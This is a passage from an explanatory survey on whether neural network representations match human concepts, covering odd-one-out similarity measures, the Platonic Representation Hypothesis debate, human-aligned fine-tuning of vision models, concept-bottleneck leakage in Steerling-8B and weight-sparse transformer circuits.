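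If a network learns a distinction easily, but experts still can't after long practice and with long descriptions, people may well be unable to learn it. No experiment could prove that they never will, since better teaching might still succeed. The most likely obstacle seems to be the number of signals involved. A distinction that weighs ten thousand faint signals at once might be impossible for anyone to apply by eye, even if each signal is ordinary.

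People may be able to apply a concept they can't describe, or describe one they can't apply. The grandmasters got better at using a chess concept that nobody could state. "Likely" has a one-sentence definition, but a person who knows it may still be unable to pick out the answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability. People would have to rely on a probe to recognise concepts like this, and Pierucci and colleagues propose monitoring important structures before anyone can interpret them. That could work if a feature reliably precedes some harm that people do recognise. Otherwise, people would learn from an alarm only that the feature is active.

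## Training an image model to group things as people do

Developers can train a model to group things more as people do, instead of teaching people the model's concepts. How much this helps depends partly on how different the model's groupings are from people's to begin with.

### Comparing two systems

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because the 500th activation in one has nothing to do with the 500th in the other. They compare what each system treats as similar. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. To get a network's answer, researchers multiply the activations for two pictures entry by entry and add up the results, which gives the pair's similarity. The odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair. The softmax function turns the three similarities into probabilities:

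| Pair | Similarity in a network | Probability | Similarity fitted to people | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 2 | 67% | 1 | 24% |
| Lizard and dog | 1 | 24% | 2 | 67% |
| Fern and dog | 0 | 9% | 0 | 9% |

This network's odd one out is the dog, while most people would pick the fern.

With a thousand pictures, each system has a large table of similarities. Global measures, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the two tables as wholes. Local measures look only at each picture's k nearest neighbours:

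neighbour agreement = average over pictures of (neighbours in common ÷ k)

The two kinds of measure can disagree. If one system stretches the long distances between pictures but keeps their order, each picture's neighbours stay the same, but the global score can fall.

### Plato's reality and Aristotle's neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, whatever their data and training objectives. Photographs and sentences record the same world, so a network that models either of them well enough should recover the same structure. For an idealised world, there is a proof. Certain networks learn to represent two observations as similar if they tend to occur together:

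similarity of a and b = log[P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 4%, they appear together four times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1.39. If each event also has exactly one photograph and one sentence, networks trained on the photographs or the sentences will encounter the same frequencies and learn the same similarities. Real data doesn't pair up this way, and Huh and colleagues' own counterexample is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which expresses an idea that is very hard to photograph.

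Their experiments support a weaker claim. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more like one another. The team also compared language and vision models using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for a caption (the captions it represented most similarly) matched a vision model's neighbours for the corresponding picture. But agreement reached only 0.16, meaning the models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

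Similarity scores can also rise with model size for uninteresting reasons, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out. Wider networks score higher on global measures by chance when the sample is small. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recomputed the best match many times. They then found the threshold that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time:

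calibrated score = (score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.33. Garg's correction for the Othello probes works the same way.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between neighbour agreement and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them.

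A picture's nearest neighbours depend on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, and agreement between vision and language models about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model may match it with cars in the same pose and the language model with captions about the same make. Agreement held steady when the team counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 pictures, so the models agree mainly about broad categories.

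Global convergence isn't ruled out either. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating the best match over layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correlation between CKA and size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend stayed in the same direction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers different evidence for global agreement, based on the tree of shortest links that connects all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share join nearest neighbours, so this measure mostly reflects local agreement.

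Language models also agree considerably with people about which concepts are similar. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the activations from which the models predicted the word it described. After 24 examples in the prompt, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gave the right word 89% of the time. Models that did well on this task tended to represent the same concepts as similar. Llama's similarities had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed vector.

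The model matched people's odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and the ceiling is about 67% because people disagree with each other. People had judged photographs, whereas the model had only text, so language alone seems to convey a lot of how people group objects.

### Agreement that nobody can read

People may not be able to understand a representation even if many models share it. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate way to describe. One could call such a distinction a model-native concept of both models.

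Similarity scores also can't show how readable a network is. If researchers rotate all of a network's activations together, every similarity stays the same, but each neuron responds to a mixture of what several neurons responded to before. A network with perfectly readable neurons would therefore have the same similarity scores as its rotated copy, whose neurons are much harder to read.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds an objection from philosophy, the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a pattern of activations occurs for lizards and sometimes for scaly leaves. The pattern could represent "lizard", with the leaves as errors, or it could correctly represent "lizard or scaly leaf". Two models with the same pattern would agree under either interpretation, so their agreement doesn't show which one is right.

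### Ten million synthetic judgements

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to make vision models group things more as people do. They suspected that the models capture close relationships, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals.

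The team started with THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people. It covers the same 1,854 objects, with one picture of each, too few to train a large model on directly. When the team tried this, the models overfitted, and almost all versions became worse at classifying other images from a single example. So the team used the human answers to fit a *teacher* model, which then produced many more answers.

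The teacher was SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The researchers kept its weights frozen and learned one transformation of its output x:

x′ = Wx + b

They chose W and b to match the estimated probability that people would pick each pair as the most similar, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, to preserve the similarities between near neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

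Next, the team used the teacher to sort the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities. Finally, they fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to give the same probabilities:

loss = average over triplets of [sum over the three pairs of p × log(p ÷ q)] + λ × ‖new weights − old weights‖²

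Here p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. In the lizard example, if the network is the student and the teacher has the probabilities fitted to people, the first part of the loss is

0.24 × log(0.24 ÷ 0.67) + 0.67 × log(0.67 ÷ 0.24) + 0 ≈ 0.42

It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second part discourages the student from forgetting what it learned before. (The example leaves out a constant that rescales the student's similarities.)

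### Closer to the typical answer

To test the students, the team collected a new dataset, Levels, from 473 people. Each triplet contains three pictures from different categories, three from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. The table gives the lowest and highest of seven students' rates of agreement with the majority answer. For the middle column, the team repeated the procedure with a teacher not fitted to human judgements.

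| Triplets | Original models | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different categories | 35–57% | 49–59% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 41–63% | 55–60% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two categories | 70–94% | 88–93% | 93–94% | 89% |

The human judgements mattered most for broad comparisons. One ordinary image classifier, ViT-B, initially scored 36% on these, barely better than guessing. Its score rose to 56% with the unfitted teacher and 68% with the fitted one. Before this training, it represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background, and afterwards it represented them as more similar to other animals.

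Two of the scores in the fourth column are higher than those for people, but this doesn't mean the models are better than people at the task. The last column measures how often one person's answer matches the majority of the others who saw the same triplet. A model that always gave the most popular answer would score higher than most individuals, who sometimes disagree with the majority.

The models' uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. On triplets from different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18.

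In a separate check, 49 people rated how similar the pictures were in same-category pairs on which the two fine-tuned versions of ViT-B disagreed most. They were told to ignore superficial features, such as whether a photograph was in colour. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the human-fitted version and at −0.12 with those from the other. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the two versions disagree less.

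### Learning from one example

Agreeing better with people might also help models with other tasks. In 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning improved classification when the model had only one labelled picture per category to learn from. The largest gain was on breeds of cats and dogs, where one model's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its previous level.

Students of the unfitted teacher improved almost as much, so most of this improvement didn't come from the human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute it to the teacher's own knowledge and their method of transferring it. The fitted teacher added a small but statistically significant gain. Comparing the students only with the original models would therefore greatly overstate how much human-like concepts contributed.

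The fine-tuned models were also more robust. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. The models also did better when the training and test pictures showed different kinds of the same thing, such as Dalmatians in training and poodles in the test. Even SigLIP improved on this test after learning from the answers of its own fitted version. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a sign that the human data matters more here. The result is suggestive, but the careful choice of triplets could also have helped. Accuracy rose less on corrupted images (1.8 points) and artistic renditions (1.4 points), and the SigLIP models got slightly worse.

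### Human groupings and human concepts

The experiment changed which pictures the models represent as similar, but not necessarily why. A model could group a lizard with a dog because both are animals, or because photographs of both tend to have similar backgrounds. To show that it uses the concept "animal", researchers would need an intervention like the edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. By the five tests of tracking, the study gives good predictions of how a model will group new pictures, but it doesn't locate any single concept.

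The original models may also have been closer to people than their scores suggested. When the team applied a transformation like the teacher's to student models whose weights were frozen, a smaller SigLIP model went from 43% to 62% agreement on THINGS. Full fine-tuning brought it only one point higher. The model already contained most of the information needed to group objects as people do, but weighted it differently. This was less true of ViT-B, which reached 45% with the transformation and 60% with fine-tuning.

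A change of emphasis could hide useful distinctions that people don't draw. For example, a medical model might separate two kinds of scan by a faint texture that doctors have never noticed. Training it on doctors' similarity judgements would push the two kinds together, and the model might lose the distinction that made it valuable. The penalties in Muttenthaler and colleagues' method make this less likely, and the students still did about as well at judging small distortions in image patches. But people chose the labels or made the judgements in all of these tests, so we can't tell from the results whether the models lost something that people would never have labelled.

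The distinction might also survive in directions that nobody examines. After fine-tuning, the few directions along which the activations vary most accounted for a larger share of the total variation, and plots along these directions separated animals, food and man-made objects more clearly. Someone who examined only those plots could easily miss a strange distinction in the remaining directions. A fairer test would list the groupings in the original model that match no human category, then check how well a probe can recover each of them from the fine-tuned model.

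It is also unclear which people a model should match. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements may contain errors and vary between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem of context.

### Follow-up work in 2026

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine of the fine-tuned models with their originals. Agreement with people on odd-one-out judgements rose from 48% to 58% on average. The models also predicted activity in a brain area involved in recognising objects somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.35. In eight of the nine, the representation became more like those of other vision models. Training models to group things as people do can therefore increase the convergence that Huh and colleagues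 expected from scale, although some of the increase may come from the nine models sharing a teacher.

Fine-tuning can also make language models represent words more as people do. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on people's ratings of how strongly they associate words with the senses and with bodily actions. English ratings raised the model's average similarity to people on English words from 0.16 to 0.41. Dutch ratings also helped with English words, which suggests that the model did more than memorize the ratings. Training in a question-and-answer format changed little. A gap remains on harder material. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on sarcasm and slang, the models it tested agreed with people less than people agreed with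 one another.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how well people could interpret six vision models. Interpretability correlated strongly with how much a model agreed with people about broad similarities, but not significantly with its performance on standard tasks. This is the best evidence so far that human-like groupings make a model easier to interpret, but six models is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. Repeating the measurements on Muttenthaler and colleagues' models before and after fine-tuning would test the connection much more directly.

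## Language models built from readable parts

Developers can build readability into a model from the start, rather than adjusting a trained model as Muttenthaler and colleagues did. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B makes its predictions from a list of named concepts. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers instead have so few internal connections that people can trace how one part affects the next.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

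Steerling-8B builds on the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list applies to an input, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. A model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from motion sensors might have "increased tremors" on its list. A doctor could then see how much the tremor estimate affected the diagnosis and correct the estimate if it was wrong.

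The main weakness of this design is *leakage*, in which the number for a concept carries information that its name doesn't cover. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a bottleneck for handwritten digits with only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and used images that contained no 4s or 5s. The second half of the model had to decide from the numbers for these two concepts whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so it should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

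This happened because the estimates are probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its estimated probability of being a 4 might be 0.03, compared with 0.001 for the 0, and the second half can learn to use the difference. The team had trained the concepts first, without reference to odd and even, so training them separately doesn't prevent leakage.

Two other remedies failed. When the team gave a model room for an extra, unlabelled concept, the labelled ones still carried information about one another. Removing the correlations between concepts didn't help, because two quantities can be related without being correlated. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it determines x², but the two have zero correlation.

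A model's accuracy does not reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies a person as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

### Inside Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026. The company sells this technology and has published most of what is known about the model. The fullest account is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

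A general language model needs far too many concepts for people to list by hand. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages with short phrases, grouped the phrases into clusters, and had the model name each cluster. With a few extra categories, such as tone, the final list has 33,732 concepts. A smaller network then used these concepts to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

People recognise many of these concepts. In a blind test on 34 of them, raters saw the words most typical of each concept and judged how well various names fitted. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people 3.50. The labels on the text are rougher, averaging 2.94 out of 5 for relevance when a language model rated them on new passages.

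Steerling is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can write several at a time. Its transformer computes an activation h for each token, which an ordinary model would convert directly into scores for the possible words. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + (u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …) + ε

Each K is the learned direction of a named concept, and k is its strength, between 0 and 1. The Us and us do the same for concepts that the model discovers for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The final step multiplies h by a row of weights W for each possible token, so every concept makes a separate contribution to the token's score:

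contribution of concept i to token y = kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y)

Suppose the model is writing a database query, and a named concept for database commands has strength 0.9. If the concept's direction times the row for "SELECT" is 4, the concept adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the score for "SELECT". If the other concepts add 2.0 and ε adds 0.4, the score is 6.0, and 60% of it comes from the named concept.

The arithmetic is exact, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Since ε is defined as h minus the concepts, the parts always add up to h, and anyone could split an ordinary model's activations in the same way using random directions. An earlier design, which Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe, had no ε, so everything really did have to pass through the concepts. In Steerling, it is up to training to keep ε small and the concepts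 meaningful:

loss = prediction + λ₁ × concepts + λ₂ × reconstruction + λ₃ × independence

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong tokens. The second compares the strengths of the named concepts with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its strengths across the tokens:

strength in the passage = 1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

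Concept strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens give a value of 0.78 for the passage. The reconstruction term trains the discovered concepts to account for what the labelled concepts leave out, and the independence term penalises correlation between the two groups. To limit leakage, training also replaces the model's estimates of the labelled concepts with the labels themselves, always at first and less often later.

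Information can still leak despite these measures. The independence term detects only linear correlation, so it would miss a relation like the one between x and x². *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts side channels that bypass the concepts as a route for leakage, and ε is such a channel. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if a concept named "sports" also encoded gender, its contribution to the score would be correct but its name would be incomplete.

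*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test worth running on Steerling. The test replaces each concept's strength with the average for examples that have the same label, then checks whether accuracy drops. A drop means the model was using information in the exact strengths. LF-CBM, an image model, leaked strongly in this way, and Steerling's strengths are also continuous.

Guide Labs does report how much of the output depends on ε:

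concept share = (|named| + |discovered|) ÷ (|named| + |discovered| + |ε|)

Each term is that part's contribution to a token's score, and the average concept share for Steerling-8B is 87.6%. This figure combines named and discovered concepts, so the named ones alone might contribute much less. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts contribute 3, the discovered ones −3 and ε 1, the concept share is 86%, even though the concepts cancel out and the score equals ε's contribution.

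### What the model discovered

Steerling has about 100,000 discovered concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) interprets them by listing the tokens that each one makes most likely. One stands for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages, and others for typing errors, broken Unicode characters and numbers written as words. Discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on an automatic measure of coherence, while named ones mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45. But a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp.

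The token lists describe how a concept affects the output but not what activates it. They work well for British spelling, but a concept such as "this argument is circular" may not favour any particular words. Anything the model learns that isn't on the company's list has to go into these discovered concepts, into ε, or into the transformer itself. Researchers still have to interpret that knowledge by labelling features after training, as they did with Claude's feature dictionary.

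### A test in medical triage

There is little independent evidence, and it is discouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Steerling-8B on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard. The model detected the hazard in 51 of those 144. They then tried to correct its mistakes on the physician-written cases by changing the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.

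| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off 20 hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two rows wasn't statistically significant. Switching the hazard concepts off also helped most, though one would expect the opposite if they represented danger. Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts contribute very little, because 99.92% of their strengths were below 0.01. This doesn't follow, since the remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts leaves about 27 active, which could be plenty for one token.

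Steerling could also barely do the task in this test. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it may have had little knowledge for the concepts to bring out. Guide Labs had released only a base model, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. I think the result shows that a named concept isn't automatically a useful control, but it is weak evidence about whether the names are accurate. A fairer test would use a task that the model can do. The public release also lacks the training code, so it is hard for outsiders to train a matching model without the concept layer and compare the two.

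A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raises a more general worry, that training a model to display the right concepts could make it look interpretable while something else determines its output. Steerling is built so that its concepts affect its output, but the concept layer comes after the transformer, so the transformer could still determine the output through computations that never appear among the concepts. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

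### One weight in a thousand

To make the computation itself readable, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The networks started dense and gradually became sparser, and the sparsest kept only about one weight in a thousand. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few places, so it is hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

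The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of parts that can still do the task when every other part is frozen at its average activation. When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depends on it.

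One of these circuits closes quotation marks. Python accepts single or double quotes, but a string has to end with the kind it began with. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. At the opening quote, one neuron in an early layer signals "this is a quote". It is positive for both kinds.
2. Another neuron signals which kind, with a positive value for double quotes and a negative value for single ones.
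3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second. A positive result makes the model write a double quote, and a negative one a single quote.

The attention head gives each earlier token a weight, softmax(query × key), and adds up the tokens' values using these weights. Suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at an opening single quote and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value at the quote is −1. The quote gets 94% of the weight, so the head outputs −0.94 and the model closes with a single quote.

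Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1. But two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This description of the circuit is unusually good because it predicted an error that nobody had seen.

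The researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. The central parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them, so even these parts may do other things in other texts. More complex tasks still involved neurons with several roles. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

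### A bridge to an ordinary model

Since people will mostly use dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, and added *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's at every step. The training rewarded accurate translations. It also rewarded hybrids, which begin in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's answers.

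To test the link, the researchers gave the models a string that began with a double quote, changed the sparse model's signal for the quote type, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, which made a line ending in "return True" look like one ending in "while True", had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so it could miss parts of the dense model's activations, as other dictionaries do.

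### Whether readable models fall behind

The usual objection to readable models, that developers won't use them if they are less capable, is well founded for weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Making a network sparser at a fixed size makes it easier to read but less capable. Both readability and capability improve if the network is made larger with the same number of nonzero weights, but the team could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

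The reported drawbacks of Steerling's design are much smaller. Its concept layer makes up about 4% of its parameters, a share that shrinks as models grow. Guide Labs says the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in data and training methods.

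Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the layer. They conclude that it adds a small, fixed penalty that doesn't grow with scale, but the trend lines are too uncertain to settle this for very large models. For ordinary next-token models, the estimated loss with unlimited computation was 1.86 without the layer and 1.19 with it (90% interval about 0.5 to 1.6), which would mean that the layer eventually makes a model better. The researchers attribute the steeper improvement with the layer to the smallest models, in which the concept list takes up most of the parameters.

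Steerling-8B, with 8.4 billion parameters, appears to be the largest published language model of its kind. It and the sparse models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so they are not evidence that a readable model can compete with the leading ones.

The concept layer probably reduces efficiency so little because it leaves almost all of the transformer unchanged. It names the concepts used in the final step, but the 8-billion-parameter computation that selects them is no easier to follow. The sparse models make that kind of computation easier to follow, but they are much less efficient. If single neurons in ordinary models are already as readable as Cammarata believes, readable connections are harder to obtain and, on present evidence, also reduce efficiency more.

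Gao and colleagues suggest two uses for sparse models that don't require them to be as capable as leading dense models. Researchers could build a series of sparse models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and look for the same mechanisms in stronger dense models. The bracket error is a small sign that this could work. They could also bridge a sparse model to a leading dense one on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception. That would take far less computation than explaining the whole model, but researchers would have to choose the right tasks in advance.
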